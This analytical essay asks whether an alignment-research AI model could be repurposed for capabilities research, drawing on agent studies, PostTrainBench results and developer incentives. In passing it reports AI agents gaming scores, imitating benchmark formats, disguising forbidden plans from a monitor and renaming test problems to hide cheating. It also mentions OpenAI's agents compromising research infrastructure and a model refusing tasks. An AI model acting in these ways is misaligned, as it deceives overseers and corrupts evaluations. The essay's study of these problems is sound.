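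The humans never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which were lucky. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. The same caution applies to the figures Anthropic highlights for deception, where the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs and the six human ideas closed an average of 20%. The price difference is more reliable. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, excluding the GPU, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

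The more serious problem is that humans are the wrong comparison for locating a lead. A company deciding whether to repurpose the system already has Opus 4.8, so it would need to know how much better Opus 4.8 does in this harness than in an ordinary one.

### How much did the harness add?

Chen and colleagues came closest to an answer when they removed parts of the harness and reran the search on sycophancy. After 150 scored methods, the complete system had closed 23.3% of the gap. It closed 17.1% without the forum, which let agents see one another's results. It closed 20.7% with neither internet access nor the literature survey, and 29.4% with the survey but no internet access.

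The differences between these numbers are probably noise. Each number comes from a single run, and when Chen and colleagues repeated a condition, the results varied by more than the gaps between conditions. Taken literally, the numbers would also mean that removing internet access improved the system by six points. The forum and the survey may well help, but these results can't be used to estimate how much the harness contributes.

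The two studies also conflict on how to build a harness. Different starting directions helped a great deal in April, but in August, giving five agents five different human ideas on jailbreaks made no difference to the result over seven runs, and the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. A further 30 runs that each started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that didn't. A fixed workflow hurt the agents in April, yet the August agents did well in a fairly rigid cycle. The models and tasks were different, so both results could be right. If so, a harness that gives a lead in alignment research might not give one on another task or with the next model.

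More is known about what went into the findings. On sycophancy, Chen and colleagues limited one search to plain supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. That search could use any data it chose, and it closed at most 4.5% of the gap. A search that could also train the model towards a steadier version of itself reached 18.7%, and the unrestricted search reached 26.4%. The winning recipe altered the model's internal activity to make it less sycophantic, then trained the model to behave that way without the alteration. Someone who read the recipe could apply it without the agents, the harness or Claude.

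Some of the scores came from cheating. A monitor reviewed the agents' records after each run and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 of them the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a luckier score, in 10 it had imitated a benchmark's format, and in 8 it had disguised a forbidden plan. Some methods fell into more than one group. Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. The rate covers only the cheating the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

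### A weaker model training a stronger one

In most of these experiments a strong model improved much weaker ones, but Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 try to fix all ten failures together in a slightly stronger model, an early checkpoint (a saved, unfinished version) of Claude Opus 4.8. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and the checkpoint 158. The checkpoint had received some initial training with alignment-relevant data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

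In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 training examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, though that procedure also has to address problems the audit didn't cover, such as political bias. The 65% is probably somewhat too high, because it is the best of many attempts on the same audit that guided the search. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

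Even so, the experiment shows that a model can help train a stronger one, at least when the gap between them is small. Sonnet 5 did this even though it could only write training data, not propose new training methods. The same restriction had eliminated most of the agents' gains on sycophancy in the smaller model. An analyst therefore can't rule out uplift just because an alignment-research model has weaker weights than the developer's best general model. The weaker model might be cheaper to run in large numbers, or available while the stronger one is still in training.

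This doesn't yet amount to marginal uplift. Chen and colleagues didn't give the same job to another general model, or to Anthropic's engineers with their ordinary tools, so nobody knows how much of the 65% Anthropic could have achieved anyway. And the training reduced unwanted behaviour in the checkpoint, which is different from making it more capable.

### Where a lead could still come from

Neither study tested repurposing. The agents always worked towards an alignment score, and the August study's only requirement for general capability was that a method must not damage it. Both systems were general models in a harness, and neither team reports giving the agents any specialised training. Their weights were therefore identical to those of the general models and gave them no lead over those models.

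The code for both harnesses and the main findings are public, so any company that could use Opus 4.8 in August could have assembled nearly the same system if it had the computing power. That system belongs in the company's baseline. The main August runs were cheap, but Chen and colleagues also did two larger runs, on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each used 96 high-end GPUs for a week, eight for each of twelve agents, which is more than many outsiders could afford. But this advantage comes from owning the computing power, which would help a capabilities team just as much with an ordinary general model.

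Anthropic had resources that outsiders presumably could not get, including the early Opus 4.8 checkpoint and the production infrastructure. These could give it an advantage over a rival with the same agents. But its own capabilities team would have had both without any alignment-research model, so they are also part of the company's baseline. To get ahead of that baseline, the alignment team would need something the capabilities team lacks, such as an unpublished improvement to the harness or a model trained on thousands of private research logs. The logs are the more durable advantage, because a rival can copy a harness from a good description but would have to rerun the experiments to get the data.

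## Testing whether the lead carries over to capabilities research

A model that is ahead at alignment research may be no better than a general model at capabilities research. The April and August studies did not test this. Comparing the two kinds of work gives a rough idea of how much of the lead should carry over, but to measure how much does, a developer has to give the alignment-research model and its general models the same capabilities tasks.

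### How much the two jobs overlap

The August study fits Leike's view that empirical alignment research is mostly ordinary machine-learning work. An agent trying to make a model better at mathematics would do much the same things as the agents in that study, but try to raise a different score.

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) made no distinction between alignment and capabilities research in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*. They built 281 practice tasks to teach AI agents *post-training*, the stage of development that turns a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. In each task, the agent has to train a model to score higher on a dataset. About 15% of the tasks use safety datasets, and these run through the same interface as the tasks on mathematics or medicine. An agent that practised only on the safety tasks would still learn how to choose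 data and fix a failed training run, though Gao and colleagues didn't test how much that would help with other subjects.

Other parts of alignment research have less in common with capabilities research. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes what AI systems would need before people could hand nearly all safety work over to them. Redwood wants to improve abilities that this work depends on and that AI companies might otherwise neglect, such as philosophical skill, reasoning about messy conceptual questions and good judgement where feedback is poor. Its aim is for AI to automate safety work earlier relative to the arrival of more dangerous capabilities. If a developer built its alignment-research model this way, much of the model's lead would be in skills that most capabilities research uses less.

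Redwood Research also expects extra thinking, relative to extra computing power, to help this kind of safety work more than it helps capabilities research. If so, a model with better ideas would be somewhat less useful when repurposed, because the capabilities team would still need computing power to test those ideas. Redwood also suggests that fully trusted safety work might require learning from very little data as efficiently as top human experts do, while AI could probably speed up capabilities research enormously without this ability.

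The same weaknesses hold back alignment and capabilities research. Researchers in both fields have to choose experiments before they know what will work, and interpret results that fit several explanations. A model that reasons badly when nobody knows the right answer will waste computing power in either field. Even if a skill is only useful for alignment, the method that produced it may work for other skills. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, is not specific to one subject. If an alignment team found a way to make a model much better at philosophy, the capabilities team could try the same method on research planning.

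Redwood accepts part of this, saying that some general acceleration might be unavoidable and that making AI systems generally more useful would clearly speed up AI progress. The disagreement is mainly about whether a developer can improve a narrow skill without also improving the general reasoning behind it. That seems possible for proving theorems in one branch of mathematics, a skill Redwood says some safety agendas might need, but much less likely for judging which research ideas are promising.

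### Capabilities research is easier to check

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute distinguish *crisp* tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from *fuzzy* tasks, on which reasonable experts may disagree. They argue that fuzzy tasks are especially common in alignment research. A capabilities researcher can train a model, score it on a benchmark, change the training and try again. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a model would do something harmful once people rely on it, but can't safely find out by letting it try. The researcher then has to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal.

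Bowkis and colleagues are most worried about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as combining evidence that isn't independent. Suppose ten experiments all suggest that a model is safe. If each had an independent 20% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten were misleading would be about one in ten million. If all ten relied on the same assumption, and that assumption had a 20% chance of being false, the chance would be 20%. An AI system that learns from reviewers' approval won't necessarily get better at such tasks, because it may learn to make the mistakes reviewers miss.

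Carlsmith draws a similar contrast. He thinks capabilities research benefits a lot from clear quantitative measures of success, such as how accurately a model predicts text, and he calls fields that have them "number go up" domains. But he adds that some alignment research has such measures too, and that capabilities research also involves research taste, forming hypotheses and interpreting data, so the two fields differ in degree.

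A repurposed model might do better at its new task than at its old one. Suppose a model proposes a hundred ideas and five of them work. In capabilities research, its owner could test all hundred and keep the five. In alignment research, suppose reviewers recognise every good idea but catch only 80% of the bad ones. They would accept 24 ideas, 19 of them bad, without knowing which. The model's ideas would be equally good in both cases, but the model would be much more useful for capabilities research.

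Proposing a hundred ideas and having them tested would not give the repurposed model a lead over a general model, which could do the same. Developers can train a model directly on a clear score, so general models are likely to be strong already on the tasks that are easiest to check. After repurposing, the model could become more productive while its lead over general models shrinks.

The model's lead on fuzzy alignment tasks may also be partly an illusion. If the model has learned to write research that impresses reviewers, it will seem to be ahead until someone tests it on a task with an objective score.

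### What general models can already do

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents can do post-training on their own. An agent gets a small base model, a benchmark to improve it on, internet access and ten hours on one high-end GPU, but no starter code or training data. The 28 tasks combine four base models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) with seven benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, coding, function calling (using software tools correctly), creative writing and medical advice. The agent may not train on the test questions or submit a different model. Another AI model checks for violations, and a run that breaks the rules gets the base model's original score.

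The untrained models averaged 7.5%, and their developers' own post-trained versions averaged 51.1%. The best agent in the original March 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 23.2%. Agents sometimes beat the official versions on a single benchmark. One using GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But Google had to make a model that was good at many things, while the agent only had to improve one score.

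The low scores are also easier to raise than they look. Base models often fail because they give answers in the wrong format. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, the untrained models averaged 18.1%, which is more than most of the agents achieved by training them. The researchers expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. They thought agents would probably need reinforcement learning, training on a stronger model's outputs, or new methods to go much further.

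General models have since passed that mark. The best agent in the conference version of *PostTrainBench* scored 27.9%. *TrainExplorer* (2026), which introduces a new harness for post-training, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 32.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 36.2%, each in its own company's programming tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had scored 9.9%. An alignment-research model that scored 30% in March 2026 would have been well ahead of the general models at the time, but behind them a few months later.

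General models do worse on research that has no score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues tested this twice for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Each time, they gave AI agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing power, and the central research question of an unpublished paper, so the agents couldn't look up the answer. They then asked the paper's authors to grade the result. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions.

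Two papers are a small sample, and graders who have already answered a question may be hard to impress with a different approach. Still, these results suggest that a lead would matter most on open-ended questions. If general models can already do the engineering, an alignment-research model that is also good at engineering adds little. Progress on open-ended questions requires judgement close to what Redwood wants to improve for safety work.

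### A test with three arms

To find out how much of a lead carries over, a developer could run the same tasks in three arms, with the same total computing budget for each:

1. The best available general model works in its own harness.
2. The same general model works in the alignment harness.
3. The alignment-research model works in the alignment harness.

For capabilities tasks, the developer replaces the alignment score in the harness with a capabilities score. All arms should have access to the same research notes, or the alignment-research model might win by looking up what the alignment team has already discovered. The computing budget has to cover running the agents as well as the GPUs they use for experiments. PostTrainBench fixes only the GPU time, and the cost of model use ranged from under $35 to about $910 per run of all 28 tasks.

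The scores in this example, out of 100, are invented.

| Arm | Alignment tasks | Capabilities tasks |
|---|---|---|
| General model, own harness | 40 | 50 |
| General model, alignment harness | 52 | 53 |
| Alignment-research model, alignment harness | 60 | 54 |

On the alignment tasks, the alignment-research model leads the general model by 20 points. Moving the general model into the alignment harness closes 12 points of that gap, so the other 8 come from the weights. On the capabilities tasks, the lead is only 4 points, with 3 from the harness and 1 from the weights. Points on the two sets of tasks aren't equivalent, so we can't conclude that exactly a fifth of the lead carried over. But more of the benefit seems to have carried over from the harness than from the specialised training.

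If the capabilities team could use the alignment harness with its general model anyway, only the last point is a lead over the baseline. If the alignment-research model is just a general model in an alignment harness, the second and third arms are identical and the weights contribute nothing. A developer could add a fourth arm that runs the alignment-research model in the general model's harness, to check whether the specialised training helps only in the harness the model trained with.

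A one-point difference is hard to detect. In the main PostTrainBench results, the standard deviation between repeated runs of the same agent was between 0.8 and 4.5 points. If the standard deviation is σ and the developer averages n runs in each arm, the standard error of the difference between two arms is

σ√(2/n).

If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, three runs per arm give a standard error of 1.6 points for the difference between two arms, so a one-point lead could easily be noise. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take 32 runs per arm, or 96 runs across the three arms. At the prices that Rank and colleagues give for Claude Opus 4.6, this would cost up to about $150,000, which a large AI company can afford. Small experiments like these can still miss a lead that only appears in large training runs.

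### Evidence on harnesses and specialised training

Researchers have separately measured how harnesses and specialised training affect performance on PostTrainBench, though not for an alignment-research model. The table compares the same general model in two harnesses. OpenCode is an open-source harness that works with many models, and AutoTrainess adds guidance from human experts on how to train models.

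| General model | First harness | Second harness | Difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | OpenCode, 7.7 | Codex, 19.7 | 12.0 | Rank and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | OpenCode, 14.9 | Gemini CLI, 18.1 | 3.2 | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenCode, 17.3 | Claude Code, 17.1 | −0.2 | Rank and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex, 19.0 | AutoTrainess, 26.9 | 7.9 | *TrainExplorer* |
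| GPT-5.5 | Codex, 27.2 | AutoTrainess, 27.8 | 0.6 | Gao and colleagues |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Code, 31.7 | TrainExplorer, 39.0 | 7.3 | *TrainExplorer* |

The value of a harness depends on the model it is used with. AutoTrainess seems to have helped GPT-5.4 a great deal and GPT-5.5 hardly at all, although Gao and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on a less powerful GPU than the benchmark specifies, which may have hidden some of the benefit. A developer therefore needs to test the alignment harness with the general model that its capabilities team would use.

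The TrainExplorer harness has some of the same features as the August alignment harness. An agent first picks promising training strategies from a library of more than 300 papers. Other agents then propose a change, carry it out and analyse the result, altering only one part of the training at a time. With this harness, GLM-5.2 scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol did in Codex. In tests on one small base model, the complete system scored 37.8, compared with 32.5 without the planning stage and 34.2 without the rule about changing one part at a time. The literature survey had no clear effect in the August alignment study, so the same feature may be worth more in one kind of research than in the other.

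The headline gain of 7.3 points is less general than it looks, because about 3.3 of those points, under the benchmark's weighting, come from function calling, where GLM-5.2 went from 48% to 92%. The six other benchmarks together account for the remaining 4 points.

Gao and colleagues kept the harness the same and changed the weights. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, on 324 recorded sessions in which other AI models had done post-training tasks. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above the 29.5 they measured for GLM-5.2, a much larger model. Training a model specifically on capabilities research can therefore make it much better at that research.

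Much of this gain came from avoiding basic failures. Before fine-tuning, the model completed at least one training run in only 15 of the 28 tasks, and afterwards it did so in all 28. The strongest general models already manage this, so the same training would probably help them less. The improvement was also uneven. Few of the recorded sessions on difficult mathematics had been successful enough to keep, and the fine-tuned model remained weak at improving other models' scores on competition mathematics. If alignment training works in a similar way, it should help most with capabilities tasks that closely resemble the alignment tasks the model was trained on.

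### How the results can mislead

A false lead can most easily arise when the general model is run in a way that makes it perform poorly. In PostTrainBench, GPT-5.3 Codex scored 13.8 at its medium reasoning setting and 17.8 at its high setting. GPT-5.1 Codex Max did better at medium than at high, so using the same setting for every model would also be unfair. The time limit matters too, because Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving for all ten hours. In the invented example above, if a poor setting had lowered the general model's score on capabilities tasks from 50 to 46, the total lead would have appeared to be 8 points instead of 4.

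A developer can reduce this problem by allowing the same amount of tuning in each arm, on practice tasks that don't appear in the final test. If the developer also fine-tunes the alignment-research model on capabilities tasks before testing it, the general model should get the same fine-tuning. Otherwise the developer may credit the alignment-research model with a gain that any suitable general model could have had, like the one Gao and colleagues produced in Qwen.

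An alignment-research model might refuse capabilities tasks because its developer trained it to, and these refusals can hide a lead. An evaluator who counts each refusal as a failure would be measuring the model's willingness to help, which the model's owner might be able to change with a little more training. Independent testers had a similar problem with Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model ranked highest on the questions it answered itself but dropped significantly where testers counted refusals as failures.

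Some testers let Claude Opus 4.8 answer the questions that Claude Fable 5 refused. This realistically shows what a customer would get, but it would distort a three-arm test. If the general model answered whenever the alignment-research model refused, those answers would count toward the alignment-research model's score, and the two models would look more alike than they are. It would be better to report the refusal rate separately and, if the owner could make one, to test a version that doesn't refuse.

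A benchmark also stops being informative when several systems are close to the maximum. On PostTrainBench's function-calling tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%, and GPT-5.4 in AutoTrainess averaged 97%. Another three-point improvement would take the older model to the maximum, so these tasks can't show a large lead over it. PostTrainBench-Lite, a cheaper version with 12 tasks, has a lower ceiling. It scores each trained model as

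(score − base score) / (official score − base score),

and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. An agent that merely matches the official post-trained model gets 1, and so does an agent that far exceeds it. If the alignment-research model's lead were in going beyond what human developers had achieved, this score would miss it.

Cheating is harder to correct for. Rank and colleagues flagged 23 runs in the later part of their evaluation. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best overall score, accounted for 12 of the flags in 84 runs. In one case, it took test problems and renamed the functions in them, apparently to disguise where the problems came from. Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train a base model and then submitted the official post-trained version instead.

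If evaluators miss a model's cheating, its score is too high. If they catch it, the model gets the score of an untrained model, even though it might have done well by following the rules. An alignment-research model that is no better at capabilities research than a general model, but cheats less often, will therefore seem to be behind if evaluators miss the general model's cheating and ahead if they catch it. Evaluators can avoid both errors by closing the loophole that the model used and rerunning the affected tasks in every arm.

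## Judging the developer's commercial incentive to repurpose the model

A developer that finds a lead in such a test still has to decide whether to use it. The developer is the first actor to examine because it needs nobody's permission and already has the weights, the computing power and staff who know how to retrain the model. A thief or a rival would have to obtain at least one of these. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that OpenAI alone used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025.

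### The choice as an inequality

A developer that cares about money, and about alignment only as far as it chooses to, would repurpose the model if

vU > S + D + R.

U is the marginal uplift, and v is the commercial value of one unit of it. S is the cost of switching the model to the new task. D is the value the developer itself puts on the alignment work it gives up, and R is its expected loss from reputational damage and regulatory action.

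Any of these costs can be small. Switching may take only a new task and a new score. A developer can also copy the model, so that alignment researchers keep using one copy while a capabilities team runs another. D is then the value of the alignment work that could otherwise have used the second copy's computing power, which is zero if the capabilities team uses its own share of computing power. R depends on whether anyone finds out. OpenAI and Anthropic already announce that AI does much of their research, so repurposing might embarrass a company only if it had promised to reserve the model for alignment.

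Suppose, for illustration, that a developer is about to spend $1 billion on a training run, so each percentage point saved is worth $10 million. If S is $3 million, D is $10 million and R is $7 million, the costs total $20 million and repurposing breaks even at an uplift of two points. In the earlier example, the repurposed model saved one point more than the developer's general model, which isn't enough to cover the costs. If the general model had saved only 6%, the uplift would be four points, worth $40 million, and the developer would repurpose the model. On a $5 billion run with the same costs, repurposing would break even at 0.4 points, so smaller uplifts justify repurposing as training runs grow, unless the costs grow too.

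### Does the incentive rise with the uplift?

If U is zero, the left side of the inequality is zero and any cost should stop the developer. The incentive to repurpose a model therefore tends to rise with the marginal uplift. A developer has little reason to repurpose a model with no lead, and little would happen if it did. But past restraint is weak evidence that a developer won't repurpose a model with a large lead, because its earlier models may not have been worth repurposing.

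The argument assumes that the downsides of repurposing stay the same as the lead grows, but they might grow too. A model that is much better at capabilities research is probably also better at some alignment research, so repurposing it gives up more alignment work. If D rose as fast as vU, a larger lead would not make repurposing more attractive. This could restrain a developer only if the two uses compete for the same computing power and the developer values the alignment work highly.

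In some cases, a developer might also repurpose a model that has hardly any lead. If the alignment team's copies sit idle at night, using them for something else displaces no alignment work, so a tiny lead is enough. Repurposing also takes very little effort if the harness is easy to reuse. A capabilities team could copy the alignment team's code and run it with its own general model, without anyone at the company having to decide on repurposing. The uplift would usually be small in both cases, although the earlier results on harnesses suggest there could be exceptions.

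A developer may also turn to a weaker model because it can't fully use its best one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company restricted its Astra model to higher-security research environments on 7 August. In the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the following week. The number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of these GPUs before the restrictions, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

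OpenAI thinks researchers moved their work from Astra to other models and cites anecdotal reports, though one week of data can't prove it. It expects computing power placed under new controls to shift naturally to other uses. An alignment-research model that the controls didn't cover would be an obvious use for it. Such restrictions also lower the baseline against which uplift is measured, so the incentive to repurpose the model still follows the uplift.

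Scarce computing power is a more awkward exception. A developer short of GPUs may want the alignment team's GPUs more than the team's model. If it reassigns them to the general model, alignment work will shrink even though nobody has repurposed the alignment model. Something close to this reportedly happened at OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI pledged 20% of its secured computing power over four years when it announced the Superalignment team in 2023. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said the team never received anything close to that amount. The team got its computing power from the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra GPUs between budget meetings, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests.

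According to one of these people, OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. The New Yorker reported, according to Tech Brew, that the team got around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. If that is a share of the same total, it fits the last reading, under which OpenAI could hardly have broken its promise before the fourth year.

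The team published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which introduced the measure that Anthropic's agents later worked to raise. But Kahn reports that a lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned those who remained. Goldman (2024) describes the change as folding the team into the company's broader research.

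This evidence is limited because Kahn's sources were anonymous, OpenAI did not respond to his questions, and the sources disagreed about what caused the shortage. Five of them said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. That would mean the shortage was partly due to Sutskever losing influence. Another source said the team had lacked computing power from the beginning.

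The wording of the pledge also gives OpenAI a partial defence. When OpenAI announced it, the company said the 20% was for the problem of superintelligence alignment and that it expected many teams to contribute. It later told US senators that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company. The pledge's four-year period doesn't end until July 2027.

OpenAI's team never built the automated alignment researcher it had planned, so there was nothing to repurpose. The episode is mainly evidence about D. Less than a year after describing this work as critical to its mission, OpenAI seems to have decided that the GPUs were worth more elsewhere. A team that can't get the computing power its company publicly promised probably couldn't stop the company from repurposing the team's model.

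### What the developers report about their own research

OpenAI's goal has also changed since 2023, from an automated alignment researcher to an automated AI researcher that would advance both deep learning and alignment. OpenAI wants to build it by March 2028 and points out that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". If one model does both jobs, there is no separate alignment model that could be ahead of the general one. Switching the model between jobs costs the company almost nothing, and it only has to decide how much computing power each job gets.

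Both companies published figures in 2026 on how much of their research AI already does. The figures in the table come from OpenAI's post, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and Raj's *AI is now building AI*, which covers the measurements Anthropic released in September.

| Company | Measure | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% | May 2026 |
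| Anthropic | AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26%, up from under 1% in February | August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Share of research computing power that goes to safety | About 6% | 13–20 July 2026 |
| Anthropic | The same share for AI-driven research | About 12% | 13–20 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Agent workdays per human workday | 3.1 | Mid-August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Successful 4–8 hour agent tasks that needed human intervention | Over half | Six months to July 2026 |

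Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. This is the second-highest level on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Claude either led or worked with people on more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development, but hadn't reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

All these figures are self-reported. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic calculated its index from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 measures how long agents run, which is weak evidence of how much they get done. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than its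 usage figures might suggest, because computing power and the tasks hardest to automate will limit it.

Staff impressions are even harder to interpret. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview, then the company's latest model, gave them about four times the output they would have without AI. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR had also found in its own research that calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. This matters for the inequality because a developer acts on the lead it believes it has. If staff overestimate how much an alignment-research model helps them, the developer may repurpose one that adds nothing.

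The value of a given uplift is uncertain too. Anthropic estimated that its staff's uplift would have to be roughly ten times larger before it doubled overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean a roughly 40-fold speed-up of research labour and rejects it, guessing that about fivefold would be enough. Suppose that progress grows as a fixed power of the speed of labour,

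progress = (labour speed)^a.

If the rate of progress is proportional to the speed of research labour raised to the power a, then a depends on how much labour must speed up to double progress. Anthropic's estimate is 40-fold, which makes a equal to ln 2/ln 40, or 0.19. Redwood's is fivefold, which makes it ln 2/ln 5, or 0.43. A repurposed model that sped up research labour by 10% would therefore speed up progress by 1.8% on Anthropic's estimate and 4.2% on Redwood's, so it would be worth more than twice as much to a developer that agreed with Redwood as to one that agreed with Anthropic.

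METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, provides some outside evidence. Globaia summarises the main findings. Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, mostly by assisting researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

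If this is roughly right, a separate alignment-research model at Anthropic would have to beat a general model that is already very useful for capabilities research to be worth repurposing. The gain from taking the safety teams' computing power also looks modest. If Anthropic moved the entire 12% of AI-driven research that goes to safety, the rest of its AI-driven research would have about 14% more computing power (12/88). A company in a close race might still want that gain, but it would lose all of its automated safety research, so even a developer that puts a low value on such research might hesitate.

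### Reasons for restraint

Alignment work also helps to sell products. InstructGPT was an early example. Work on prompt injection is another, because few businesses would want an agent that obeys instructions hidden in a web page. A developer that stopped using its alignment-research model on such problems could lose customers, which makes D larger.

This protects some alignment research better than the rest. After Leike's resignation, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn describes their approach as emphasizing tests of models in development much more than theories about how to make future ones safe. A developer that wants a product to sell this year has less reason to protect a model used to research the supervision of superintelligence, because nobody can yet tell whether a method for it works, whereas customers can tell whether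 today's model follows instructions.

The pauses of 2026 are better evidence that safety can outweigh speed. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Anthropic announced in August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Both companies gave up research time they could have used to compete.

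OpenAI's pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, which had already brought the company unwelcome attention. Repurposing an alignment-research model might involve no breach or victim, so the company would be under much less pressure to stop. The pause was also only partial, as OpenAI continued some research under stronger controls.

Both companies have also promised to let in outside evaluators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's internal risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as those Anthropic has published. Altman has pledged that OpenAI will do the same. Evaluators with that access could discover that a company had repurposed a model, which would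 raise R.

METR's assessment, which began earlier and is separate from the embedded evaluators, gives an idea of how well this might work. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say that Anthropic had done so. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He said that publishing what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and might give others a roadmap for going faster.

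That worry is reasonable, and it would also apply to a repurposed alignment-research model. The more the model sped up capabilities research, the stronger the case for keeping its contribution secret. Evaluators might then know about that contribution but be unable to tell anyone in useful detail. They may also depend on the developer in other ways. For example, METR says it uses access and tokens (units of model use) from AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, in its research.

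Statements about slowing down are weaker evidence than either the pauses or the evaluators. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, midway through the period when METR found that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before. Anthropic says it would expect its published measurements to shift if companies coordinated on the pace of development, which suggests that competition now affects how much of its computing power goes to safety.

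### Would a non-profit behave differently?

A non-profit such as LawZero should have a weaker incentive. It has no leading commercial model whose sales would benefit from faster capabilities research, so v is small, and alignment is its main purpose, so D is large. Its marginal uplift might still be high, because it has no strong general model of its own to use instead. So although the incentive rises with the uplift for any one developer, a developer with a higher uplift than another needn't have a stronger incentive.

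This could change if LawZero needs more money. OpenAI also started as a non-profit, and Contrary Research, an investor's research arm, describes internal tension over its direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. It quotes one person's view that anyone who accepts that much money has to generate a return. Fortune's *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026) shows that a stated purpose can change too. LawZero's reliance on donated computing power limits what it could do with a repurposed model, but might also make a commercial partner more attractive.

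LawZero is a non-profit, but its motives matter less if a commercial developer receives the weights of its guardrail or can fine-tune it. In that case, the relevant incentive is the developer's.

### What outsiders could check

The share of computing power that goes to safety is the easiest sign to publish. Anthropic's figures cover a single week, which could have been unusual. Quarterly figures that use the same definitions would show whether the share falls when a new alignment-research model arrives or when a competitor releases something impressive. The definitions matter because much research advances both safety and capabilities. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, notes that when computing power advances both equally, Anthropic counts it as capabilities work, which makes its safety figure conservative. A company that counted it as safety work could report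 a higher share without changing its research.

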